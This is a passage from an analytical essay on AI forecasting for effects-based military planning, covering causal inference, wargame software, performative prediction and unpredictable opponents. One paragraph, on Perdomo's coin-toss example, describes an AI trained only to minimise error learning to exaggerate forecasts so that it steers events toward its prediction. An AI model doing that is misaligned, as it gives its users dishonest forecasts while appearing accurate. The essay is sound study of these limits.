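The first formula uses the mix of governments that attackers chose to black out, and the second uses the mix among all governments. Someone who knows only that a capital has been blacked out should put the chance of a concession at 60 per cent. A planner deciding whether to cause the blackout should put it at 45 per cent, or 20 per cent if he knows that this government is strong.

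The second formula works only if the records show which governments were weak. If they do not, data from a million more confrontations would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. A superhuman modeller might infer a government's weakness from other evidence, such as defections or bond prices, but it would also have to recognise every other condition that affected both the attacker's choice and the government's response.

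### Why wars make poor experiments

Medical researchers avoid the problem by deciding at random which patients get a drug, so that the two groups differ only by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 45 and 35 per cent at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 370 confrontations in each group. Commanders would have to decide at random how to act in about 750 similar confrontations.

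Historians have far fewer wars to study, and each differs from the others in many ways that could matter. They also have no control group. Milošević gave in under bombing in 1999, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it. For an action nobody has tried, such as a new type of cyberattack, the records contain no cases.

An engineer also lacks precedents when he asks what would happen if a particular power line failed for the first time. He can still answer, because he knows the equations that govern the grid and can change one term in them. A planner has no such equations for a government, so he must either learn the causes from data or rely on somebody's theory of them.

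### The case for AI planners

Some American officers and intelligence teachers think that AI could supply what planners have lacked. Staffs usually work backwards from the end state that a commander wants, as EBO did. In *Boids Cycling Boyd's Loop*, Farmer (2021), a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, proposed that AI instead start from the present position of both sides and search forward through their possible moves and countermoves. The enemy in this search would adapt to each move. Staff officers would then judge which of the resulting plans were acceptable.

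Farmer argued that people plan by analogy with wars they remember. In 2008 Georgia's commanders prepared for a repeat of the fighting in Abkhazia and South Ossetia in the early 1990s, but Russia launched an all-out invasion. He thought that enough information had been available to warn them, and that a search grounded in physical facts would be less prone to this error. He also hoped that AI would find moves no officer would think of, as the program AlphaGo did when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

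His model for the search is minimax, a method from chess programs. For each possible move, the program finds the opponent's most damaging reply, then chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The rules of chess determine exactly what position follows from any move, so the program can make every interventional forecast from the rules alone. In war, somebody has to supply a forecast for every branch of the search tree. A faster search can compare more branches, but if the program is wrong about how a government reacts to losing its bridges, every forecast that follows from that reaction is wrong too.

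Better measurement of results might improve those forecasts. *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (DeWees, 2018) defined an effect as a change in an adversary's intentions. DeWees, an Air Force captain studying judgement and decision-making at Harvard, thought that people avoid the hard question of what effect an action will have by answering easier ones. They ask what effect they want, what would happen to a stereotyped enemy, or what they can see here and now. They also tend to overestimate how much fear an attack will cause and underestimate how much anger. This matters because frightened people are more inclined to stop fighting and angry people to retaliate. He proposed using algorithms to measure both emotions from voices, faces and text, over a wide area and for weeks after an attack.

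Such measurements would be valuable, but they would not by themselves show what the bombing caused. If people in bombed districts sound angrier than people elsewhere, the bombs may have angered them, or the attacker may have bombed those districts because they were already hostile. Comparing the same district before and after would help, unless something else changed at the same time. DeWees himself wrote only that AI could bring planners closer to an answer.

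Kerbel and Pike (2020), in *Anticipatory Intelligence and Adaptive Influence*, wanted analysts to build simulated societies and test policies on them before using those policies in the real world. Both taught at the US National Intelligence University. They rejected the habit of describing a country's political, military, economic and other systems separately and adding up the results, because behaviour comes from how groups compete and compromise. Their example of what simulation can do was a model of Long House Valley in Arizona, whose inhabitants left around 1300. The model matched the archaeological record only after its builders gave the simulated people different lifespans and ages at childbirth.

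However, a match with the past is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers can adjust a simulation until it fits, and two simulations that fit equally well may give different results for what would have happened if someone had dug a canal. Kerbel and Pike themselves called simulations "understanding aids, not answer machines" and wrote that policy will always have unintended consequences.

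### Street fights against live opponents

Computers were already doing part of a planning staff's work by then. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, an Army program that turned a commander's outline into a plan of up to 500 actions, including estimated enemy reactions. CADET took about 20 seconds on a laptop to do what usually took three or four officers two to eight hours, though the commander still supplied the strategy.

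DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried something closer to Farmer's idea in a programme called RAID, which ran from 2004 to 2008. The software tried to predict what guerrillas in a city would do next and recommended countermoves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reported its first two experiments, in which people controlled both sides in a simulated battle. One side had 72 foot soldiers and five armoured vehicles, and the other had 60 guerrillas. They fought for about two hours in one square kilometre of a city, and RAID predicted up to 30 minutes ahead.

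Each commander played the same scenario twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts, several days apart and in varying order. Five experienced wargamers played the guerrillas and could use any tactics they liked. They said afterwards that they could not tell whether they were facing the software or the human staff.

RAID's side scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would do at least that well about 24 per cent of the time by luck. In the second experiment, RAID's average score was 75.5 and the staff's was 72.3. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent that researchers usually require. RAID's advantage was much clearer in predicting movement, where the staff's average error was twice RAID's. In some games RAID predicted the paths of 19 of the 20 guerrilla teams to within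 one building.

These first experiments left out much of what makes war hard to predict. Both sides could see the position and strength of every unit. RAID recognised demoralised guerrilla teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did, but the experimenters had told some teams which emotions to act out. RAID detected four of the guerrillas' nine attempted feints, and the staff detected three.

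In later experiments the enemy could hide, and each side began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of its opponent's forces. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, drew circles around each estimated enemy position and widened them until they contained half of the true positions. A radius of 76 metres or less was enough for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, compared with 115 metres or less for the same share of the human staff's estimates. These results show that software could outperform experts at inferring where hidden fighters were at that moment, but they don't measure how well it could predict where the fighters would go next.

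Kott and Milks had hoped to use real battles, but very few had reliable enough records of what the enemy had been doing, so they had to use simulated battles, in which the computer logged every position. Someone testing forecasts of a cabinet's decisions would have even fewer good records, and no computer log of what the ministers had been thinking.

### A computer model of Afghanistan

DARPA and US Joint Forces Command also built COMPOEX, a system for planning effects-based campaigns across a whole society. Planners put diplomatic, military, economic and other actions on a timeline, and the software simulated the consequences for areas such as politics, security and the economy. It was meant to reveal higher-order effects and unintended consequences before anyone acted.

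The modellers spent about 600 working hours on a version for Afghanistan, drawing on a two-day workshop where experts set out theories of the conflict. *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) evaluates a two-week trial of the system by 25 people with military or civilian experience. In the second week, they used it to explore 592 different actions.

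Hansberger and his colleagues measured understanding by asking the planners how closely concepts such as the Afghan government and regional power brokers were related. They compared the answers with those of a former adviser to the American embassy in Kabul. Over nine days, the similarity between the planners' answers and the expert's nearly doubled. There was no control group, so the planners may have learned as much from talking to each other as from the software. The expert could also have been wrong.

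The planners rated COMPOEX's value for prediction at about the neutral midpoint of a seven-point scale, and its value for exploring the situation much higher. Hansberger and colleagues welcomed this because they thought planners should use such models mainly to develop explanations.

The trial measured the planners' performance and opinions, so whether the simulated effects would have occurred in Afghanistan remained unknown. To find out, someone would have had to carry out the plan and compare the results with the forecast. Even then, with hundreds of actions under way at once, it would have been very hard to tell which had caused which effects. The models also depended on the workshop's theories. If the experts were wrong about why villages supported the Taliban, the software could turn their mistake into a detailed, persuasive forecast that was false.

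### Societies whose rules somebody knows

According to DARPA's *Ground Truth*, little was known about whether the connections that social models find are causal or "mere correlations". To measure how well social scientists can find causes, DARPA's Ground Truth programme had four teams build simulated societies with hidden rules and other teams study them from outside. Because the builders knew the rules, the other teams' findings could be checked against them.

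The researchers could collect data and run experiments that no real society would allow. They then had to map the causes at work, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions that would achieve a given goal. The programme ran the exercise three times, changing the simulations each time. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores. The table gives the third-round scores for the two teams that took part throughout, listing the University of Chicago before Johns Hopkins University.

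| Simulated world | True causal links found | Predictions in the acceptable range | Prescriptions in the acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 17%, 15% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| Financial governance | 15%, 15% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Disaster response | 7%, 16% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 11%, 13% | Not scored | Not scored |

Across all three rounds, neither team found more than 27 per cent of the true causal links in any world, and many of the links they reported were false. Naugle and colleagues found some evidence that teams performed better when they understood the causes better, but none that they performed better when they had more data. With so few teams and worlds, the statistical tests could easily have missed a real benefit. When a third team analysed everything the simulations had produced, instead of the data the other teams had chosen to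 collect, its causal maps improved for two of the worlds and got worse for financial governance. *Does big data serve policy?*, the Chicago team's own account (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022), answers the question in its title with "Not without context".

These results are discouraging for a planner who hopes to map an enemy society, since even the most complicated of these worlds was a computer program with fixed rules. The prescriptions are more encouraging, because in five of the six scored cases in the table, a larger share of a team's prescriptions than of its predictions fell within the acceptable range. The two tests had different questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But a person can know that a flood barrier will reduce deaths without being able to predict how many people will die, and an attacker may sometimes know that an action will help without being able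 to predict its exact effects.

The results that would matter most for EBO are those of the prediction and prescription tests for the geopolitical conflict. The teams completed these tests, but a fault in the simulation's results made them impossible to score. The programme tested the methods of human teams several years ago, and a current AI might do much better. Testing one on the same simulated worlds would be an inexpensive way to find out.

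### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have since done well at a task that does involve interventions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, researchers might show a message about climate change to some randomly chosen participants and compare their opinions with those of participants who had not seen it. The 70 experiments had 105,165 participants and measured 476 effects. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to answer as various Americans would under each condition, and used the simulated answers to predict the effects.

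The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. GPT-4's training data probably included reports of some of the experiments, but the correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished ones. Because random assignment separates the effect of a message from the kind of person who tends to see it, these were successful forecasts of what an intervention would cause.

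A correlation measures whether the larger predicted effects go with the larger real ones, and would stay the same if every prediction were doubled. The outcomes were also averages over many people, which are much easier to predict than one child's school grades because individual differences largely cancel out.

In 2025 Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu went beyond surveys and tested a language model on 276 field experiments from economics, which record what people do in ordinary life. It predicted 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but did much worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are closer than most subjects to the questions at stake in a war.

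Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model that predicts individual choices, by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and still did well when the researchers changed the story or the structure of a task. For each prediction, Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices in the same session, whereas someone forecasting whether a ruler will surrender has no series of that ruler's earlier surrenders to learn from.

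In a persuasion study published in June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's minds and behaviour, rather than predict how others would affect them. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is direct evidence that an AI can produce a chosen effect on people, but only indirect evidence of foresight, because a persuader can try an argument, see how the listener responds and switch to another. The listeners were also willing to talk, and a donation is a much smaller commitment than ending a war.

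### If this, then what?

AI forecasters that match top humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup have been weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. It found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the question. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. This account is second-hand, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the test.

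Even a perfect answer to a conditional question might not help a planner. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster in 2025 asks whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The correct answer could be yes only because a bad economy had made voters turn to the Democrats. Concluding that voting for them harms the economy would be the same mistake as concluding that blackouts raise the chance of a concession by 40 points.

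An AI could try to correct for this by forecasting separately for every combination of relevant conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but easy for a machine. This method uses the "do" formula with more values of z. It gives the right answer only if the list includes every condition that matters and the forecast for each combination is sound. At least one company already does something similar, although nobody has published a test of how well it works.

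The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. A researcher can replay a saved game many times, with and without a change to one decision, and compare the range of outcomes. Historians can't do this because they see only what followed the decision that was actually made.

### From many small cases to one large one

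In each of the successes, unlike in a national crisis, people could check forecasts against many outcomes and discard methods that did not work. RAID's designers could run dozens of battles, Hewitt and colleagues had hundreds of effects to predict, and Centaur learned from millions of choices. Most of the outcomes also arrived quickly. DARPA's target for the final phase of RAID was to forecast five hours ahead, whereas a planner in March 1999 would have needed to forecast 78 days ahead.

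Parts of a crisis resemble these smaller cases. An attacker might want to know whether commuters will stay at home when the trains stop, whether a message will make conscripts less willing to report for duty, or which street a patrol will take. Many people face such choices, and researchers have run experiments on similar ones, so a good AI could probably forecast these responses better than an EBO staff could. But nearly all the experiments studied people in peacetime. A bombed population may respond differently, and nobody has tested how well the predictions would transfer to one.

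Prediction is harder when the outcome depends on a few people. If each of 1,000 citizens independently has a 60 per cent chance of wanting the war to end, the share who do will almost always be between 57 and 63 per cent. Real public opinion swings more than this, because citizens influence one another. But if a single ruler has a 60 per cent chance of accepting terms, even the best possible forecaster will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

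A superhuman modeller might still learn more about rulers than this implies. It could study thousands of smaller decisions made under pressure by ministers, generals and company directors, and work out which causes operate in all of them. The evidence from RAID, COMPOEX and Ground Truth doesn't rule that out. But a planner could hardly check whether the modeller had succeeded. Suppose one AI estimates the chance of a concession at 45 per cent with a blackout and 35 per cent without, while another estimates 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The planner orders the blackout and the government concedes. The result slightly favours the second AI, but it can't show whether the government would have conceded without the blackout.

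## What happens when a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts?

Suppose an AI correctly puts the chance that an enemy government will concede after a blackout at 45 per cent, and the estimate leaks. The leak may frighten the government's lenders and encourage its opponents, so the chance is no longer 45 per cent. This dependence of an outcome on what people predict or believe about it is called reflexivity. It differs from chaos, which makes the weather hard to forecast even though the weather does not respond to forecasts.

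The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Enough depositors believe it and queue for their money, and the bank fails. In another of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each arms against what it takes to be the other's offensive moves, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies occurred only in human affairs; predictions of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not influence its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

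Such mistakes are hard to detect, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that he was right. Merton found a test for one of them. White trade unionists in the United States excluded black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of those workers, shut out of unions and short of work, then had little choice but to take strikers' jobs. In industries where unions later admitted them, black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes, which suggests that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

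### Why secrecy is only a partial cure

People may react to a forecast they have heard, as the depositors did, or to what the forecaster does because of it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, whether or not the applicant knows about the bank's prediction.

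Keeping a forecast secret can stop people from reacting to it, but not from reacting to the actions it leads to. If a military staff secretly forecasts that a village will turn hostile and orders raids there, the raids might turn the villagers hostile. The villagers could also guess the forecast from the raids.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, which may. By that definition, an attacker's forecast stops being private once he acts on it, even if he keeps the document secret.

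### A forecast that comes true after everyone has heard it

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it predicted. Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, showed that this effect does not by itself make accurate forecasting impossible. A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can announce a number that will be right once they have reacted.

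For an invented example, take a city that expects air raids. Every evening the radio announces what share of the population will disperse into the countryside for the night. People are keener to go if they expect clear roads, so the more departures the radio forecasts, the fewer there are. If it forecasts a share p, then

share who disperse = 0.9 − 0.6p

A forecast that nobody will go sends 90 per cent of people out of the city, and a forecast that everybody will go sends out 30 per cent. If the radio says 80 per cent, only 42 per cent leave. For a forecast to come true, it must equal the share that it produces:

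p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

If the radio announces 56.25 per cent, 56.25 per cent of the people leave.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general result with a drawing. The forecast is on the horizontal axis of a square and the outcome is on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 per cent, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. A curve shows the outcome that results from people's response to each forecast. It starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in behaviour, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true.

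If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the army reserves the main road for its own use whenever the radio forecasts that at least half the people will leave. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, the road stays open and 80 per cent leave, so the forecast is too low. If it is 50 per cent or above, the road closes and 30 per cent leave, so the forecast is too high. Greater intelligence could not find an accurate forecast to announce, because none exists.

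According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps like this are common in practice because decision-makers often act only when a prediction passes some threshold. An opponent who wants to falsify predictions can also create such a jump on purpose.

Even where an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know fully how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Suppose half the city ignores the radio, and 80 per cent of that half leave regardless. The accurate forecast is then about 65 per cent. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that everyone believed the forecast would announce 56 per cent and see 68 per cent leave.

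*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that when people across a whole economy act under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result refutes the claim that reflexivity always makes prediction impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that prediction is possible in any particular case.

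### Learning from the last reaction

A forecaster who does not know how people will respond to a forecast can try to learn by observing their reaction, correcting the forecast and announcing it again. For a machine-learning model, this means retraining it on data that its own predictions have affected. Performative prediction, the field that Perdomo and colleagues founded, studies when this process settles. They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have reacted to its predictions, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

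On the first evening in the table, the radio forecasts that a share of 0.8 will leave. On each later evening, it announces the share that left the night before.

| Share who leave if the forecast is p | Accurate forecast | Shares who leave on successive nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.5625 | 0.42, 0.65, 0.51, 0.59, and ever closer to 0.5625 |
| 1.2 − 1.4p, but never below 0 or above 1 | 0.5 | 0.08, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on |
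| 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.3 | None | 0.3, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, and so on |

With the original formula, each night's error is 0.6 times the previous night's and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle. In the middle row, people react more strongly. An accurate forecast exists, but each correction overshoots by more than the last until the whole city leaves one night and stays at home the next. In the last row, the response jumps and the forecasts alternate forever.

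Perdomo and colleagues proved that a model's predictions settle under repeated retraining if the population reacts weakly enough to them and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, the reaction is weak enough if moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. They showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions does not hold.

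Retraining becomes slower as the reaction approaches that limit, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes. If each round leaves 0.6 of the error, about nine rounds reduce it to a hundredth of its starting size. If each round leaves 0.95, it takes about ninety. Mistakes also matter more near the limit. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) considers several models that retrain at once and affect one another's data. If each round shrinks their distance from the stable point to a fraction a of what it was, and adds a new error of at most e, they end up within

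e / (1 − a)

of that point. With new errors of 0.02, this is 0.05 if a is 0.6, but 0.4 if a is 0.95.

A planner forecasting nightly movements might have time for ninety rounds, but one forecasting a government's surrender would see only one outcome. We also can't learn from the theorems how strongly real people react to predictions. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that kept retraining its model, they used real credit records but had to assume how applicants would respond.

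### Working out the response instead of chasing it

A better modeller could calculate the stable forecast instead of reaching it by repeated correction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if the response follows a straight line and does not change, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the first row of the table, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.42 led to shares of 0.42 and 0.648. Lowering the forecast by 0.38 therefore raised the share by 0.228, which is 0.6 times as much. From this the forecaster can work out the formula and, on the third evening, announce 0.5625, the forecast that matches the share it produces. The same method works when people react so strongly that ordinary retraining would never settle, as long as the observations come from the straight part of the response.

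Hardt also shows how to make retraining settle under strong feedback, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The forecaster adds a penalty for large predictions, which makes each correction smaller. In the middle row of the table, a penalty that halves every new forecast would make the forecasts settle at about 0.35. But 71 per cent of the people would then leave every night, so the forecast would be stable but badly wrong. A forecaster who has worked out the strength of the feedback can undo the penalty's effect and recover the accurate forecast of 0.5.

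The two-round calculation can mislead if the response changes between rounds, because the forecaster cannot tell how much of the change in behaviour was a reaction to him. A superhuman modeller might need fewer rounds, or none, if it could infer the response from other evidence. GPT-4 has successfully predicted the average effects of messages in survey experiments, which suggests this is possible for some peacetime audiences.

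The arithmetic is the same for a secret forecast that affects people only through actions. Suppose a village left alone has a 20 per cent chance of attacking passing patrols. Analysts secretly report a chance h, the army carries out more raids the higher h is, and the raids raise the true chance to 0.2 + 0.5h. A report of 40 per cent would then be accurate, but only because the raids had doubled the chance of an attack. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points of this kind to echo chambers, since the data that a model produces give no reason to change it. To discover the effect of the raids, the analysts would need an interventional forecast of what the village would do without them.

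### Random forecasts

Even when people's response changes abruptly as the forecast changes, a forecaster can still be right on average. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always pass broad tests of calibration, which check whether predictions agree with outcomes on average, by choosing at random among several forecasts. This holds however people respond, provided outcomes stay within fixed limits and the response to a given forecast does not change.

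The city with the closed road shows what such a result is worth. On 40 per cent of evenings, chosen at random, the radio announces a figure just under 50 per cent, and 80 per cent of the people leave. On the other evenings it announces exactly 50 per cent, and 30 per cent leave. The average share who leave is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

Over a year, the average forecast and the average outcome agree almost exactly, although half the city never leaves on any single night. Perdomo warns that such forecasts are often undesirable. He shows that they can pass much stricter tests than agreement on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. They would be of little use to a planner who has to know how many people will be on the roads tonight.

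### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy. His critique, which Perdomo describes as a turning point in macroeconomics, is that a past statistical regularity may fail once a government bases its policy on it, because the regularity came from behaviour that people had adapted to the old policy. The usual example is that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might try to keep unemployment low by allowing permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

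An attacker could make the same mistake with electricity. Suppose he finds from records that each accidental power cut in an enemy country halved factory output for a week. He plans a blackout every month and expects the same effect each time. But accidental cuts were so rare that few firms had bought generators. After the second blackout many firms buy them, and if generators save two-thirds of the output that would otherwise be lost, each further blackout reduces output by only a sixth. The owners may buy generators just to keep their machines running, without knowing what the attacker predicted or wanting to prove him wrong.

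Better data on the old regularity would not have helped, because even a perfect experiment, with power cuts at random times, would have measured only the effect of rare, unexpected cuts. Pearl's formula would correct for the attacker's choice of targets, but it would still use responses from when blackouts were unusual.

Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what their options cost. A modeller who knew the price of a generator and the cost of a lost week of production could predict when firms would start buying generators. A superhuman modeller should be much better at this than an EBO staff, since much of the evidence is in invoices and catalogues. Governments are harder to model this way, because their aims are less clear than a factory owner's and may change during the war.

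### More than one accurate forecast

In the air-raid city, people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits" and calls those who do what they expect others to do "trackers". Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Soldiers deciding whether to desert may be trackers too, because desertion is safer if many others desert.

In an invented army of trackers, 10 per cent of the soldiers desert if the forecast is 30 per cent or lower, and 90 per cent desert if it is 70 per cent or higher. Between those two points, the share rises in a straight line. If the soldiers believe any forecast they hear, forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent all come true. The 50 per cent forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 51 per cent would lead 52 per cent to desert. The other two are stable, because small errors in them don't change how many soldiers desert.

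A superhuman modeller could find all three forecasts, but it could not choose between them on accuracy alone. The army's own commander would want it to announce 10 per cent and the enemy would want 90 per cent, and either forecast would be correct. If both sides broadcast, the result depends on which one the soldiers believe. Palacio-Vera concludes that among trackers the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. Greater intelligence may help a forecaster earn credibility, but the soldiers have good reason to distrust an enemy's broadcasts.

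A forecaster can also improve his score by influencing the events he predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or predicting better under present conditions, from steering, or pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A coin-toss example by Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can conflict. For instance, an event might have a probability of 0.6 + 0.2f after the forecaster announces a probability of f. The honest forecast is 0.75, which matches the resulting probability and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. If he announces 0.83 instead, the probability rises to only 0.77, so his forecast is too high. But the event is now closer to certain, and his expected score improves to 0.183. An AI trained only to minimise such errors could therefore learn to exaggerate when its forecasts influence events.

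The accurate forecast may also describe a bad outcome. If the city's mayor wants as many people as possible to be safe from the bombs, 56.25 per cent is a poor result. The radio could get 90 per cent of them out by announcing that nobody was going to leave, though people would soon stop believing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between predicting events accurately and wanting to influence them, and notes that doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. Effects-based planners also wanted to change behaviour, so a model that could predict its own influence would be more useful to them. They would still have to specify which outcome it should aim for. In Merton's example of two nations that expect a war, a forecast of war and a forecast of peace might both come true if both sides believed them, so accuracy alone would not favour the forecast of peace.

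## Can an opponent who tries to be unpredictable defeat a stronger modeller?

An enemy at war often gains when the attacker's forecast fails, whereas the people in the air-raid city wanted to be safe and did not care whether the radio's forecast came true. The enemy may vary his habits, plant false evidence, or let local commanders act alone, as Iran's decentralised command did in 2026. Making such changes on purpose to defeat an opponent's methods is called counter-adaptation. A superhuman modeller could foresee some of these changes, but the enemy can try to allow for that too.

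### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed to prove that some choices are unpredictable however much the predictor knows. His proof concerns a person who meets three conditions:

1. He must choose one of at least two options, and is able to carry out any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the difference between his best and worst options.
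3. He knows all the information the predictor has about him, and can work out what follows from it before he must choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that an opponent who wants to be unpredictable will take the north road. The opponent can work this out, so he takes the south road and the prediction is false. True information therefore can't imply any prediction of his choice. The predictor can't fix this by reversing his prediction, because the opponent can work out the reversal and respond to the final prediction. Scriven compared the result to Gödel's theorem in logic. New knowledge makes new predictions possible, but at every stage some choices still can't be predicted.

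In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven's proof relies on an unstated assumption that both sides have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the person's reasoning, which includes an attempt to reproduce the predictor's reasoning, so the more one side calculates, the more the other has to.

A simple invented case shows the difficulty. Before the deadline, the predictor can do p steps of calculation and the person can do a steps. Each must reproduce all of the other's steps and then do ten more of his own:

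predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 10

person finishes only if a ≥ p + 10

They can't both finish, because p would then have to be at least p + 20. If the predictor can do a million steps and the person a thousand, the predictor finishes and the person never learns what to avoid.

Lewis and Richardson concluded that a powerful enough predictor could predict any given person, and that a powerful enough person could evade any given predictor, but this doesn't mean that anyone could evade every predictor. They also considered a person who can delay his choice until he finishes calculating. If the predictor could also take as long as it needed, both might calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson considered impossible even in principle. In war there is usually a deadline anyway. For example, a supply convoy has to leave before the garrison runs out of food.

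A human staff facing a superhuman modeller would not meet Scriven's third condition, because it could not finish the calculation and would not know which of its messages the modeller had read. Scriven accepted that a predictor with secret data can succeed while the data stay secret. But acting on a prediction may reveal it, so he advised the predictor to save such knowledge for when the gain would be very large. In the Second World War, the Allies instead used such knowledge often but hid its source. When decoded messages gave them the position of an enemy convoy, they often sent an aircraft to "discover" it before they attacked.

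The second condition also limits how far the proof applies to EBO. A convoy commander may care little which of two roads he takes, so long as the enemy guesses wrong. A ruler deciding whether to surrender has far more at stake and is unlikely to choose the worse option just to spoil a forecast. He may well hide his willingness to surrender, since an attacker who knew of it could demand harsher terms. Hiding it makes his decision harder to observe but doesn't change it.

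### Tossing a coin

Someone who can't out-calculate his opponent can choose at random instead. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the predictor wins if the choices match. If the other player chooses heads with probability q, the best any predictor can do is win with probability

max(q, 1 − q)

At q = 0.6, the predictor wins 60 per cent of the time by always guessing heads. At q = 0.5 he wins half the time, and no amount of intelligence or computing power raises that figure. A choice made at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In this game, a weak player can protect himself completely by tossing a fair coin.

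The coin must be fair, and the player must act on the result. Some computer programs generate "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who learns that value can predict the numbers, so a careful player would use a physical source such as electronic noise.

People are bad at being random without help. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against visitors and looked for patterns in their choices, such as whether they switched after a loss. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53 per cent. That advantage is small, but luck would almost never produce it over so many rounds. The machine had a tiny memory, and a modern AI with a long record of someone's choices should do better.

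Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described how to beat it. A player who tracked everything in the machine's memory could repeat a pattern until the machine relied on it, then break the pattern. Shannon calculated that a player who did this perfectly would win three rounds for every one lost, though he thought it extremely hard to do in one's head. By exploiting its opponent's patterns, the machine became predictable itself. A machine that tossed a coin would have won less against careless visitors, but nobody could have beaten it in the long run.

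Even experts with much at stake don't choose perfectly at random. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) studied serves in major tennis matches and found that players won about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as game theory predicts for a good mixed strategy. But the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

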